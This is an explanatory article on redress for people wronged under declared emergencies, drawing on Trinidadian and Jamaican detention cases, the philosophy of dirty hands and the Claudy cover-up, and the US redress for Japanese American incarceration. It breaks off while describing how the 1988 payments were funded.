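# Redress for wrongs committed in declared emergencies

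## What emergency wrongs are and what redress consists of

A declared emergency is a state of emergency, siege, war or martial law that a government formally proclaims and that gives it powers it lacks in normal times. Governments use those powers to detain, move or silence people, close their businesses or freeze their accounts, and some of those people turn out to have done nothing wrong. Redress is everything a state does in response to such a wrong: finding the facts, apologising, paying compensation, restoring rights and preventing a repeat. Some states have done much of this, sometimes decades late, while others have done none of it.

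In one recent case, police in Trinidad and Tobago arrested a man from Sangre Grande on 24 November 2025, during a state of emergency. They searched his home and, he says, found nothing illegal. He spent the next 68 days in prison under a preventive detention order, which a minister signs on police advice, and was released without charge on 31 January 2026, when the emergency ended. Speaking on condition of anonymity, he told Anna-Lisa Paul of the *Trinidad Guardian* that he never saw a magistrate, that sleeping on a metal bed had left him with constant back pain, that his bank had since ended its dealings with him, and that the aftermath was worse than the detention. This is his own account, but he denies any part in crime, and the state let him go without trying to prove otherwise.

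He was one of many. Felmine reported in the same newspaper that 117 people were freed when the emergency ended, and that police had carried out 151 detention orders and said they had evidence against 36 people. Criston Williams, a lawyer for eight of the detainees, had already called for compensation and for a public apology to everyone the police held and never charged, according to the Trinidad Guardian's *Release them now! Lawyer for SoE detainees demands urgent apology* (2026). Whether the state owes them that depends on what sort of wrong it did them, if any.

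### What a declared emergency changes in law

In normal times, police who lock someone up must suspect a crime, bring a charge fairly soon and answer to a judge who can order release. Emergency rules loosen all these requirements. An earlier Trinidadian emergency is a good example because three of its detainees spent over a decade in court, and the agreed statement of facts in the Privy Council's *Precis* sets out the rules in detail. The Privy Council, in London, is the country's final court of appeal. The President declared the emergency on 21 August 2011, after eleven murders in three days and warnings that gangs would retaliate for large drug seizures.

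Regulations of the same day let a police officer arrest without a warrant anyone he suspected of having acted, or of being about to act, against public safety. A senior officer could extend the first 24 hours of custody to about a week. The Minister of National Security could then order indefinite detention, purely to prevent something the person might do. The regulations ruled out bail and habeas corpus, the procedure by which a judge makes a jailer justify a detention. A detainee could ask a tribunal to review the case, but the tribunal could only make recommendations, which the minister could ignore. The rules in force in 2026 have the same core. A Privy Council summary of a newer appeal describes ministerial orders for indefinite detention without charge.

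Under the constitution, emergency regulations stand even where they conflict with its basic rights, unless somebody shows that they are not reasonably justifiable for dealing with the situation. This clause makes lawful what would ordinarily be false imprisonment, which removes the usual ground for damages.

International law limits what a state may do in an emergency. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty in this area, allows a state to derogate from, or temporarily suspend, some of its obligations. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) explains the conditions. The emergency must threaten the life of the nation, the government must have officially proclaimed it, and each measure must go no further than the situation strictly requires. Torture, slavery, hostage-taking, collective punishment and arbitrary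 detention remain forbidden even then. The state must also keep providing an effective remedy for violations of the Covenant during the emergency. But a detention that meets every condition for a valid derogation does not violate the Covenant, so the duty to provide a remedy does not apply to it.

### Unnecessary acts, rule-breaking acts and justified wrongs

People who have suffered under such powers can have three quite different complaints.

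Some people suffer from an unnecessary act, either because there was no real emergency or because the measure did nothing useful against it. This was the main argument of the three Trinidadians. Achong reported that their lawyer told the Privy Council in July 2026 that fighting crime cannot justify an emergency unless the police are incapacitated, and that in 2011 the police and courts were working properly. Two Trinidadian courts had rejected the argument, on evidence that criminals might attack state bodies and that ordinary policing could not cope. Jamaican judges have been more receptive to detainees. In 2022 the Jamaican Supreme Court awarded Roshaine Clarke the equivalent of about 110,000 US dollars for months of detention without trial under an anti-gang emergency, according to Chappell of Reuters. A later ruling held the emergencies of 2018 to 2023 unconstitutional. Caribbean Focus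 reports that Clarke's award is under appeal and that the government said it would appeal the later ruling too. An unconstitutional emergency may still have been necessary, but the claim for money works in the same way, because without a valid emergency nothing excuses the detention. The best-known redress law, which the US Congress passed in 1988 for Japanese Americans, was also for an unnecessary act.

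A rule-breaking act exceeds even the wide powers that the emergency confers. In November 2011, a superior arrested Earl Elie, a police sergeant, while he was on duty. When Elie asked why, the officer said he did not know. Police later told Elie that he was part of a plot to assassinate the Prime Minister. Dominic Pitilal's arresting officer said only that Pitilal might be able to help with enquiries. The regulations required suspicion of something more definite, so the courts held both arrests unlawful, and each man ended up with 100,000 Trinidad and Tobago dollars. The money covered only the days before the minister signed each man's detention order, because the courts held that the detention was lawful from then on. Elie has since risen to Assistant Commissioner of Police, which suggests that the force no longer gives the accusation much weight.

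Some wrongs are justified, meaning that the act was necessary and lawful but still wronged somebody. Suppose police have solid intelligence that one of the twenty people in a building is about to set off a bomb. They have no time to find out which, and the emergency rules allow them to hold all twenty for a week, so they do. The bomb never goes off, but nineteen people have lost a week of their lives, and perhaps a job or a reputation, so that others could be safe.

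The third Trinidadian, Ashmeed Mohammed, comes closest to this in real life. Armed police who suspected him of having weapons surrounded him outside a bank, searched his van and two homes, found nothing, strip-searched him in a detention centre and released him without charge after eleven days. Unlike Elie and Pitilal, he could not show that the arresting officer lacked the required suspicion. He received no money, and the Court of Appeal ordered him to pay the state's costs of the appeal. He is an imperfect example, because the courts found that the regulations were proportionate, not that detaining him had averted any harm.

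Justified wrongs are the hardest to redress. If an act was unnecessary, the government has to admit a mistake, which is painful for politicians but easy to understand. If officials broke the rules, courts already know what to do. A justified wrong involves no mistake to admit and no broken rule to sue over. The minister can sincerely say she would do it again, so it is unclear what she would be apologising for.

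The three kinds of wrong are also hard to tell apart in practice. They look the same to the detainee, and the evidence that would distinguish them is mostly secret intelligence held by the government. If justified wrongs cost the state nothing, it has a financial reason to describe every detention as justified. The outcome of Mohammed's case depended on how his detention was classified. The agreed list of issues for the final appeal includes how much of his detention he should be paid for, but only if the proclamation or the regulations were unlawful. All these rulings are from the Trinidadian courts; the Privy Council gave judgment in *Dominic Pitilal v The Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago* on 17 November 2026.

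### Dirty hands and the moral remainder

Michael Walzer's *Political Action* (1973) is the standard philosophical treatment of why someone who took the best available course might still have wronged somebody. Walzer imagines a politician who wins office on a promise to end a colonial war and travels to the colony to negotiate with the rebels. The capital is in the middle of a terrorist campaign. The politician's officials have captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city, set to explode within 24 hours. They ask him to authorise torture. He believes torture is always wrong, and often said so when running for office, but he gives the order to save the people in the buildings.

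In a situation of dirty hands, someone does a serious wrong because every alternative is worse. Walzer thinks that a politician in this situation may have done the best thing on the whole and still be guilty. This is a stronger claim than saying that he should feel bad. A soldier in a just war may be sad about killing without believing that he has done wrong, and Walzer says that we expect more than sadness from a politician who ordered torture. His reason is that we do not cancel a moral rule when we override it for good reasons, so the politician still has something to answer for.

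Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for what is still owed or regrettable after a person wrongs someone by doing the best available act. The remainder may be regret or guilt. In a footnote, Walzer mentions a third possibility from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who suggested that a person who breaks a rule for good reasons may be left with a "duty to make reparations". Most later work on redress depends on this idea, but philosophers still disagree about whether people owe anything for justified wrongs.

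Walzer does not pursue redress for the victim. He is interested in the politician's soul and says little about the prisoner after the torture is over. He is troubled that the politician ought to receive a definite penalty for a definite crime, yet in practice "no one provides the punishment", because moral rules are rarely enforced against people acting in an official capacity. Redress approaches the same gap from the victim's side. It requires someone to pay the victim, but no one to punish the politician or hear his confession.

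The example needs care when applied to declared emergencies. The Covenant forbids torture in any emergency, so Walzer's politician breaks a legal rule, however strong his moral reasons. A necessary and lawful detention is a milder case, and one could accept that torture always leaves a remainder while doubting that a week in custody does. Walzer also later narrowed his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces how he came to reserve dirty hands for a "supreme emergency", in which the survival of a whole community is at stake. A wave of gang murders would fall far short of that standard, and few of the emergencies that governments declare would meet it. His earlier, broader view is the one that fits ordinary emergency powers. The debate continues, and *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze, 2023) surveys its first five decades.

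### The five forms of reparation

The usual terms for what might be owed come from the UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005), which distinguish five forms of reparation. Each is given below with an example of what it might mean for the man from Sangre Grande.

- Restitution puts the victim back in the position they were in before: his bank takes him back as if nothing had happened.
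- Compensation is money for damage that can be assessed in economic terms: the state pays him what he would have earned in those 68 days.
- Rehabilitation is medical and psychological care, along with legal and social services: a clinic treats his back and his anxiety at public expense.
- Satisfaction covers establishing the truth, public apology and restoring a person's good name: the minister who signed the order states publicly that the government has nothing against him.
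- Guarantees of non-repetition are changes to laws and institutions: parliament makes the review tribunal's decisions binding on the minister.

A court case delivers few of the listed forms of redress. Elie and Pitilal won only compensation. The High Court declined to award Elie an additional sum to mark the breach of his rights, on the ground that the arresting officer had acted in good faith. The man from Sangre Grande complains most about the suspicion he still faces, and satisfaction would probably do more to address that than compensation.

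The preamble to the UN text limits its scope to gross violations of human rights law and serious violations of the laws of war, and states that it creates no new legal obligations. A lawful and necessary detention therefore falls outside it, much as it falls outside the Covenant's duty to provide a remedy. One of the text's forms of satisfaction, sanctions against the people liable, would make little sense against an official who did what the situation required. The five forms are still useful as a list of options for redressing justified wrongs, but the text gives the victims of such wrongs no right to any of them.

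### Redress afterwards and redress promised in advance

Nearly everything described so far is redress devised after the emergency ends. The victims find lawyers or form a campaign, and a court or a parliament decides whether they get anything. This process is slow. The three Trinidadians left custody in December 2011 and sued in 2015, and Pitilal's award for unlawful arrest came in January 2024. Redress of this kind is also hard to budget for. Caribbean Focus quotes a warning about a hundred Jamaican detainees each winning what Roshaine Clarke did, roughly 18 million Jamaican dollars, for a total of 1.8 billion.

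The alternative is an advance commitment, a duty of redress that a state adopts before an emergency. At that point nobody knows who the detainees will be, and the government has no particular detention to defend. A minister who later signs a detention order also knows what redress the state will owe if the person turns out to be harmless.

Such a promise can be worth a lot or almost nothing, depending mostly on whether it is concrete and whether it is binding. It is concrete if it specifies who pays whom, what, and by when. It is binding if claimants can enforce it against an unwilling government. A ministerial pledge to "treat everyone fairly" is neither. A press release offering every uncharged detainee 1,000 dollars a day within ninety days is concrete but not binding, because a later minister can drop it. The right under which Elie and Pitilal sued is binding, since the state fought them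 and still had to pay. But it is not very concrete, because neither man could know beforehand whether he qualified, how much he would receive, or in which decade he would be paid.

A statute could have both properties. It could, for example, oblige the finance ministry to pay, within ninety days, 1,000 dollars for each day of detention to anyone released without charge, and let the detainee sue if the money does not arrive. A fixed rate paid without proof of individual loss is called a tariff. Mohammed would have received 11,000 dollars and the man from Sangre Grande 68,000, and neither would have had to show that anybody broke a rule. Even this statute would be only partly binding, because a parliament that can vote to prolong an emergency can usually also repeal an ordinary statute.

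## Whether a government that chose the lesser evil owes its victims redress

A statute that paid Ashmeed Mohammed for his time in custody would need a justification, because the courts found his detention lawful. Taxpayers could fairly ask why they should pay for an act that broke no rule and may have been necessary. Most philosophers who write about dirty hands assume that the victims deserve something, but they give the matter only a sentence or two. Christina Nick of the University of Leeds is one of the few who argue at length that victims deserve redress, and her main example comes from Northern Ireland.

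### The Claudy cover-up

On 31 July 1972 three car bombs exploded in the village of Claudy, killing nine people, three of them children, and injuring more than thirty. Police came to suspect that a Catholic priest, Father James Chesney, had taken part as a member of the Provisional IRA, a republican paramilitary group, but they never questioned him. According to *Do Dirty-Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations?* (Nick, 2025), the Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland concluded in 2010 that William Whitelaw, the British minister in charge of Northern Ireland, had conspired with Cardinal William Conway and the chief constable, Sir Graham Shillington, to cover up the priest's suspected role. They had arranged for him to move to the Republic of Ireland, where he worked in parishes until he died in 1980.

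Nearly five hundred people died in the conflict in 1972, and the Ombudsman accepted that arresting a priest might have inflamed it. On that reading, the officials denied justice to the survivors and the bereaved to prevent more killing. Nick adopts this reading for the sake of argument and does not vouch for the officials' motives. Unlike a detention order, the decision relied on no emergency power, and Nick notes that failing to prosecute a suspect is illegal as well as immoral. The case is still a useful example because we know roughly what the victims eventually got.

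### Counting the overridden duty twice

The argument for redress starts from an idea that the philosopher Michael Stocker called "double counting" in *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990). Suppose Whitelaw and the others estimated that arresting Chesney would lead to twenty more deaths, and decided that preventing those deaths outweighed their duty to bring a suspected murderer to justice. Stocker thought that, under most moral theories, the officials have then found the right act and can embrace it wholeheartedly. He would have them count the outweighed duty a second time, on its own. Nick (2022) explains in *Official apologies as reparations for dirty hands* that this second count comes after the decision and does not reopen it. Counting the duty twice in the decision itself would give it too much weight. The duty is counted again afterward because the families had a real claim to a proper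 investigation and did not get one.

If the families had a claim and the officials knowingly failed to meet it, the officials wronged them, even if they had an excellent reason. People who wrong others ordinarily owe them some repair, so the officials, or the state they served, owe the families some repair.

Nick complains that other writers on dirty hands seldom discuss redress for victims. They argue about how guilty the politician should feel, whether he should confess to the public and whether anyone should punish him. Even those who demand confession or punishment mostly do so to protect democracy, and Nick found only a handful of passing remarks about reparations for victims.

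Some philosophers would reject the first step, because they define rights so narrowly that nobody ever has a right against a justified act. On this view, the families had a right to an investigation except when an investigation would lead to too many deaths, so the officials infringed no right. Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, replies that this turns rights into a summary of what we have already decided, when they are supposed to help us decide. In her example, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one. Saving the five justifies this, but that justification has nothing to do with the one person's right not to be killed, so the right is still intact. The bystander may therefore have a duty to apologise and make amends.

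This fits how most people would feel about the trolley problem, but it will not persuade a determined opponent, who can call the death a tragedy and still deny that it infringed a right.

### Blame, praise and explanations

An argument by Neil Levy, another philosopher, could be used to object to the last step on the ground that a blameless official owes nothing. Levy argues that people are blameworthy only if they could have done something else that would have kept them free of blame. An official with dirty hands had no such option, so he did something bad without being to blame for it. Levy himself did not conclude that such an official owes nothing. He was writing about punishment, and Nick reports that he thought society should compensate the victims if possible.

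Nick considers three replies. One is that decent people want to make amends even for harm they could not avoid, which is true but gives nobody a duty. A better reply separates blame from what the legal philosopher Tony Honoré called outcome responsibility, meaning that an outcome can be mine whether or not I was at fault. If I stumble on the pavement despite taking care and knock a stranger over, everyone nearby has some duty to help him up, but I have it first. The officials at the centre of the Claudy case are more closely connected to the harm, because they foresaw it and chose it. But the example does not show how much they owe, since most of us would agree that I should help the man up but might disagree about whether I should pay for his torn coat.

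Nick's third reply is that the officials did act voluntarily. A patient who must choose between drastic surgery and death has no acceptable alternative, yet we treat her consent as voluntary, because otherwise she would lose control of her own life. Nick thinks we have similar moral reasons to treat an official's terrible choice as voluntary, though she admits that many will disagree. The argument for redress does not need this reply, which matters mainly to those who think the official must answer for the act itself as well as its results.

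A second worry applies if the official did act voluntarily. He made the best choice available under great pressure, and several writers, including Walzer, say we should honour him for it, so demanding reparations from him seems perverse. Nick answers that anyone who accepts that an act can be both right and wrong should not be surprised that an official can deserve praise and owe reparations for the same act. She would keep the praise private, out of respect for the victims. She also thinks that officials who repair the damage they do are less likely to get used to doing it, and so less likely to do it unnecessarily.

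Phillip Montague's objection is simpler. Suppose I promise to meet a friend and arrive late because I stopped to help at the scene of an accident. Montague thinks I owe my friend nothing more than an explanation. Nick replies that the example works only because lateness is trivial, and that an explanation would be nowhere near enough for families whom officials had deliberately denied justice. That seems right about Claudy, but it makes redress depend on the size of the harm, and people will disagree about whether a week in custody is serious enough to require more than an explanation. Even Montague's standard is demanding for governments. The Claudy families waited 38 years for their explanation, and governments often justify emergency measures with intelligence they will not disclose.

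### Harm without a wrong

Even someone who thinks the idea of dirty hands is confused can argue for redress on the basis of the harm alone. *State Amends for Lawful Harm Doing* (Murphy, Robbennolt and Wexler, 2017) discusses soldiers and police officers who lawfully kill or badly injure bystanders. It begins with the obvious difficulty that people legitimately harm each other all the time. A student who wins a university place, for example, may deprive another applicant of a career but owes that applicant nothing.

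They see several differences between the student and the state. The police put bystanders at risk, and bystanders pose no comparable threat to the police. It is also unfair to leave a loss with whoever happened to suffer it when other people got the benefit. And the law already makes some people pay for harm they were entitled to cause, including shipowners who damage a dock to save a ship in a storm. The nearest precedent for detainees is the compensation that many American states pay to people who were convicted and later exonerated, even if police and prosecutors acted lawfully. A detainee released without charge is in a similar position to an exonerated prisoner, because the state lawfully locked up both and, as far as anyone can show, neither had done anything wrong.

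Saracino (2024), in *Sorry for Being Right*, goes further and argues that harm to an innocent person is enough to create a duty to relieve that harm, whether or not anyone acted wrongly. He answers the case of the successful applicant by saying that people who enter a competition accept the risk of losing, whereas a track worker does not accept the risk of being run over. A detainee has not accepted the risk of being detained either. Saracino admits that he cannot prove the duty exists and relies on the fact that nearly everybody believes in it. That is weak support for a philosophical claim, but it may be enough for a legislature to act on.

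Basing redress on harm suits ordinary emergencies better than basing it on the dirty hands of Walzer's politician, because we don't have to decide whether a week in custody gave anyone dirty hands. But it may justify less redress. Saracino thinks that a blameless party owes an apology but doesn't have to pay compensation, and that any duty to pay falls on whoever forced the choice.

### Apologising for something one would do again

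An apology normally includes a promise not to repeat the offence. Nick imagines a cyclist who crashes into her, spills her coffee, says how sorry he is and adds that he would do the same again. Nobody would believe his apology. A minister who sincerely thinks a round of detentions was necessary has the same difficulty in apologising for it.

Nick's solution is that there can be "remorse without repudiation", a phrase she takes from a 1967 article by D. Z. Phillips and H. S. Price. We doubt the cyclist because his plans show that he does not care about the people he hits. The minister's plans can be explained by her caring about both the detainees and the people a bomb would have killed. She can truthfully say that she did the detainees a serious wrong, that it weighs on her, and that only an equally terrible choice would make her do it again. But an indifferent minister could say the same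 words, so listeners have to judge by what accompanies them, such as compensation or evidence that the choice was forced.

Saracino's test case is the British decision in late 1940 to bomb German cities. He assumes that Churchill was right because Britain then had no other way to stop a Nazi victory, and he excludes the later raids, when it had other ways. He still thinks that Churchill or a later prime minister should have apologised to the parents of infants the bombs killed, among others. The apology would have stated plainly what Britain did and whom it hurt, without accepting blame, expressing a wish to have acted otherwise or promising reform. Saracino thinks these omissions make the apology more believable, because a leader who claimed to regret the decision would be lying. Nick would object that this is too little, since someone who has done a real wrong should express remorse and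 not just sorrow. The two agree that the speaker need not pretend that he would choose differently.

Murphy and colleagues suggest a promise that even an unrepentant government could keep. When a state lawfully harms people, it should acknowledge that its agents caused the harm, find out how it happened, tell the victims and ask whether it could achieve the same end next time with less harm to innocent people. A minister may be unable to rule out detaining people again but can still promise to find out whether two days' detention would have been enough instead of seven. Murphy and colleagues also warn that silence can itself be a wrong, much as a driver who was not at fault in a collision does wrong by driving off.

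In the British government's 2010 statement on Claudy, Owen Paterson, then the minister for Northern Ireland, said he was "profoundly sorry that Father Chesney was not properly investigated" and that the families had been denied justice. Nick doubts that this was an apology, because it did not clearly accept responsibility for what a senior member of an earlier government had done. The statement also did not offer a new investigation or talks about reparations.

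### Who should pay

The natural candidate to provide redress is whoever created the emergency, and Nick agrees that this duty should fall first on the bombers. But bombers can die or disappear, and some emergencies are nobody's fault.

The official who committed the wrong may be the one who owes redress. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, describes the view of many rights theorists that whoever infringes a right acquires a duty to compensate that nobody else has. Nick leans towards making officials pay, since they took the job knowing that it would involve such choices and have considerable freedom in making them.

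Others think the people who benefited should pay. Suppose A breaks into B's house and takes medicine that saves C's life. It seems C should pay B, since A acted only for C's sake. Nick cites Jeff McMahan as a defender of this view, though he allows that the case is more complicated if A was acting in a professional capacity. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Rights Infringements, Benefits, and Compensation*, also thinks C has a duty to B, but rejects the usual grounds for it, including the principle that beneficiaries should pay simply because they benefited. Hecht thinks C has a special, strict duty to relieve B's harm because the two stand in a tragic relationship. Eggert (2024), in *Compensating beneficiaries*, argues more cautiously that victims of a lesser evil may have a claim to compensation without having one against the person who harmed them.

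In a public emergency, much of this disagreement disappears. If anyone benefited from the Claudy cover-up, it was the people whom a worse conflict would have killed. Nobody can identify them, so the only practical way to charge them is through taxes. Levy would also have the public pay, because citizens share responsibility for what officials do in their name. Nick reaches much the same conclusion for a practical reason. Whitelaw, Conway and Shillington were all dead by the time the Ombudsman reported, so only their institutions could be held to account.

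Charging the treasury has a drawback, though. Nick hoped that making reparations would keep officials from growing used to wrongdoing, but an official cannot learn anything from a payment made out of public funds decades later. Whether the state should also apologise depends on why it pays. Fornaroli (2025), in *On corrective and distributive requirements*, argues that the principle that beneficiaries should pay is defensible only as a matter of distributive justice, which concerns how people share benefits and burdens. If the state pays a detainee for that reason, the payment resembles a tax adjustment and needs no apology, but if it pays because it wronged him, the payment is incomplete without one.

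### Whether money can repair a moral harm

Hayenhjelm's *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks* asks whether compensation can ever put right a wrong as well as a loss. By Robert Nozick's standard test, compensation is full if it leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. Hayenhjelm objects that this treats theft like any other loss. If someone steals my bicycle and then buys me an equally good one, he has replaced the bicycle but done nothing about having robbed me. Under Nozick's test, a rich person could assault someone every week and still compensate them fully by paying enough each time.

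Hayenhjelm herself argues that a wrongful act carries the message that the victim counts for less, and that compensation rights the wrong only if it replaces that message with a better one. In one of her examples, members of the Bullingdon Club, an English student dining club, reportedly wrecked restaurants year after year and paid handsomely for the damage, which covered the loss but repaired nothing morally. In another, a child breaks an antique gramophone and offers the owner an entire seashell collection, which repairs the wrong morally even though it doesn't cover the loss. Hayenhjelm calls what the child offers apologetic compensation. It depends on generosity, effort and an understanding of what the victim lost. Governments find all of these hard to show, since they pay with other people's money and usually at a standard rate.

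After a long legal battle, the Claudy families eventually got money from the police and the government in a confidential settlement, without any admission of liability. In Hayenhjelm's terms, this was plainly non-apologetic. Nick still counts it as an important form of compensation, but thinks the legal battle and the lack of an admission greatly weakened it.

There is some reason to expect money to be a better remedy when the act was justified. Hayenhjelm mentions the political philosopher Gerald Gaus's argument that compensation can restore the moral balance only in such cases. Police who hold everyone in a building to stop one bomber are not necessarily treating the others as worthless. But they do give the neighbours the impression that each of the others may be a bomber, and money alone will not correct that impression.

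Hayenhjelm's most awkward conclusion for an advance commitment is that compensation offered before the harm can only be non-apologetic, because nobody can sincerely regret something they still intend to do. A daily rate fixed by law would therefore pay detainees for the days they lost without redressing the wrong. A legislature could limit this problem by also requiring the minister to write to each detainee afterwards, stating what the state did and that it has nothing against them. The letter might be insincere, but it would at least help detainees in dealing with their neighbours and banks.

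### What an institution has to specify

Even if every step of the argument is correct, it shows only that the state owes somebody something. Before anyone can obtain redress, an institution has to specify who can claim it, who must provide it, what form it takes, what the deadline is and who enforces it. In the Claudy case nobody had settled any of these beforehand.

It is not always clear who is entitled to redress. In 2002 Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, ordered subordinates to threaten a kidnapper with torture to make him reveal where he was holding an 11-year-old boy, who was already dead. A court convicted Daschner, and in 2011 the kidnapper received compensation from the state of Hesse. Nick holds that people who create the terrible choice have no claim to reparations when the response wrongs them, so her view seems to conflict with the law in this case. A statute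 on detention would similarly have to settle whether people who remain under suspicion but cannot be convicted have a claim, and whether a claim passes to the children of a victim who dies waiting for redress.

The Claudy families could seek payment from the police, the government or the Church, and their case against the diocese of Derry was still going on when Nick wrote. As redress, they wanted a further investigation, which the government refused. Nick thinks victims should help decide what they receive, which is sensible but hard to combine with a rate fixed in advance.

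Her rule for the deadline is that officials should reveal what they did as soon as the truth can no longer defeat the purpose of the act. For Claudy, that moment may have come with the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, the peace settlement for Northern Ireland. Conway had died in the 1970s, and Whitelaw and Shillington lived only a few years beyond the agreement. The Ombudsman reported in 2010. Unless someone else can overrule them, such a rule leaves the timing to the people with the most to lose from disclosure.

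Nick does not propose an enforcer and says she is leaving the problem to later work. The families had to go to court, and because their settlement is confidential, others with similar claims cannot find out what it was worth.

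## The United States: redress for the incarceration of Japanese Americans

Unlike the Claudy families, the Japanese Americans whom the US government locked up during the Second World War eventually got a law that specified who would pay them and how much. The Civil Liberties Act of 1988 gave each survivor $20,000 and an official apology, and campaigners elsewhere have often treated it as a model. But it came 46 years after the government began removing people from their homes. By then, an earlier claims law had paid very little, and researchers had found evidence that the government had misled the Supreme Court.

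### The removals of 1942

On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let military commanders exclude anyone they chose from designated areas. General John DeWitt, who was in charge of defending the West Coast, used it to remove everyone of Japanese descent. According to the National Archives' teaching site DocsTeach, 120,000 people lost their homes over six months, nearly 70,000 of them American citizens. Most of the others were long-settled immigrants whom federal law barred from citizenship. The army held them first at racetracks and fairgrounds and then in barrack camps, mostly in remote parts of the West. Nobody reviewed individual cases before the removal.

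*Personal Justice Denied*, the report of the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, the official inquiry that Congress later set up, quotes DeWitt's reasons at length. He called the Japanese "an enemy race" and counted over 112,000 potential enemies on the coast. Nobody had committed any sabotage, but he took this as "a disturbing and confirming indication" that somebody would, so good behaviour could not have cleared anyone under his reasoning.

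The detentions also continued long after their official reason had gone, so even if one might excuse the original decision as a mistake made in a panic, that does not excuse the last eighteen months. By the spring of 1943, the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and his assistant secretary, John McCloy, had concluded that there was no military case for keeping loyal citizens off the coast, but they did not say so publicly. Stimson told the Cabinet in May 1944, but Roosevelt waited until after the presidential election that November to end the exclusion. About 85,000 people were still in custody when it ended in December.

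### A claims law that covered only property

Congress first offered compensation in 1948, through the Japanese-American Evacuation Claims Act. The Saturday Evening Post's *30 Years Ago* (2018) reports that people filed more than 26,000 claims for a total of $148 million, and the government paid $37 million. The payments came to a quarter of the amount claimed, or about $1,400 per claim.

The law paid so little partly because it covered only lost property, not lost wages, suffering or the detention itself. Claimants also had to prove in detail what they had owned, which was hard for families who had left in a hurry and moved several times since. The tax authorities had destroyed many of the records that might have helped.

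According to an online history by California State University, Sacramento, the government valued losses at 1942 prices and could settle claims only up to $2,500. Anyone who had lost more had to wait for Congress to act. A family that had lost a $10,000 farm therefore had a strong reason to accept a quarter of its value. The last settlement came in 1965, after many claimants had died.

An economic study for the commission later estimated that the 1948 law had left between $810 million and $2 billion in lost income and property uncompensated, in 1983 dollars, according to the second volume of *Personal Justice Denied* (1983). The study did not estimate the cost of interrupted schooling and training.

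### The commission and the reopened convictions

In 1980 Congress created the commission to review the facts and recommend remedies. It was in effect a truth commission, a temporary official body that investigates a pattern of past abuses and publishes its findings. It held 20 days of hearings in several cities and heard more than 750 witnesses, including former detainees and former officials. In February 1983 it reported unanimously that military necessity had not justified the order, and that the causes were race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. It found no documented act of espionage or sabotage by any identifiable Japanese American on the West Coast.

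Meanwhile, two men were asking the courts to reopen their wartime convictions. Gordon Hirabayashi, a student in Seattle, had defied a curfew for Japanese Americans and refused to report for removal. Fred Korematsu, a welder from Oakland, had stayed in the area after the army ordered him out. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld Hirabayashi's conviction for breaking the curfew, and in December 1944 it upheld Korematsu's. In both cases the judges largely accepted the military's claim that the danger was real.

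About forty years later, the legal historian Peter Irons and the commission's researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found documents that the government had kept from the Court. DeWitt had written in the original version of his official report that the army could not tell loyal from disloyal Japanese Americans, however much time it had. But government lawyers were telling the courts that there had been no time for individual hearings. War Department officials had the passage rewritten and burned copies of the original, but one copy survived. The Justice Department had also known that the FBI and the federal communications agency rejected DeWitt's claims about illegal radio signals to enemy ships.

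Korematsu and Hirabayashi challenged their convictions through coram nobis, a rarely used procedure that lets a court correct a conviction after the sentence is over. Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in San Francisco, threw out Korematsu's conviction in November 1983, and an appeals court cleared Hirabayashi in 1987. Neither ruling overturned the Supreme Court's decisions in their cases.

The cases show that it can take a long time to establish whether an emergency measure was necessary when the government holds the evidence. Neither Korematsu nor his lawyers could have shown in 1944 that the official account was false. If detainees must prove that their detention was unnecessary before they can get redress, they may have to wait until the government's records become available.

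### What Congress gave in 1988

The House passed the redress bill by 243 votes to 141 and the Senate by 69 to 27. President Ronald Reagan signed it on 10 August 1988. *Public Law 100-383* (1988) adopted the commission's findings almost word for word. It stated that the government had acted "without adequate security reasons" and apologised on behalf of the nation. It also asked the Attorney General to review wartime convictions for possible pardons, and told federal agencies to review applications from people who had lost a government job or benefit generously. Canada announced a similar settlement in September 1988.

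The Act's central provision directed the Attorney General to pay a fixed $20,000 to every eligible person of Japanese ancestry who was alive on the day Reagan signed it, starting with the oldest. If an eligible person died before being paid, the money went to a surviving spouse, then to children, then to parents. The payment was exempt from federal income tax and did not reduce welfare benefits. The government had to search its own records for eligible people and could not require them to apply, whereas the 1948 law had made claimants prove their claims.

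In return, recipients gave up any further claim against the government over the removal and detention, a waiver known as a release. An eligible person could refuse the money in writing, but anyone who did not respond to the official letter within 18 months legally counted as having accepted, and could in principle lose the right to sue that way. That right had little practical value, because federal courts dismissed the main class action over the detentions as decades too late. Only thirty people refused payment, according to the Densho Encyclopedia's *Office of Redress Administration*.

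A separate part of the Act dealt with the Aleuts, the indigenous people of the Aleutian and Pribilof Islands off Alaska. Sayler (1990) reports in *Redress For Japanese Americans Under The Civil Liberties Act Of 1988* that the government moved 900 Aleuts and kept them in old canneries in southern Alaska. Congress gave each survivor $12,000. It also authorised $5 million for a community trust, $1.4 million for damaged churches and up to $15 million for land on the island of Attu.

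Congress had different reasons for these payments than for the $20,000. Japan had attacked the Aleutians, and Congress did not call the removal itself unjustified. It faulted officials for keeping the Aleuts away long after the danger had passed, giving them such poor care that many fell ill and some died, and failing to protect their property. The Aleut payments are therefore the closest the Act comes to redress for a justified emergency measure, but even here Congress was paying for bad treatment. On this reasoning, an Aleut whom the government had moved for good reasons, housed decently and sent home promptly would have had no claim.

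### From authorisation to payment

The Act specified who would pay whom and how much, but it did not provide the money. Payments were "subject to the availability of funds", which Congress had to vote separately. The budget for the 1990 fiscal year included only $20 million, enough for 1,000 people, when officials expected more than 60,000. In the summer of 1989, the campaign group NCRR held a day of protest. Its history, *Working with the Office of Redress Administration (ORA), 1988 to 1998*, says that many older people were dying each month.

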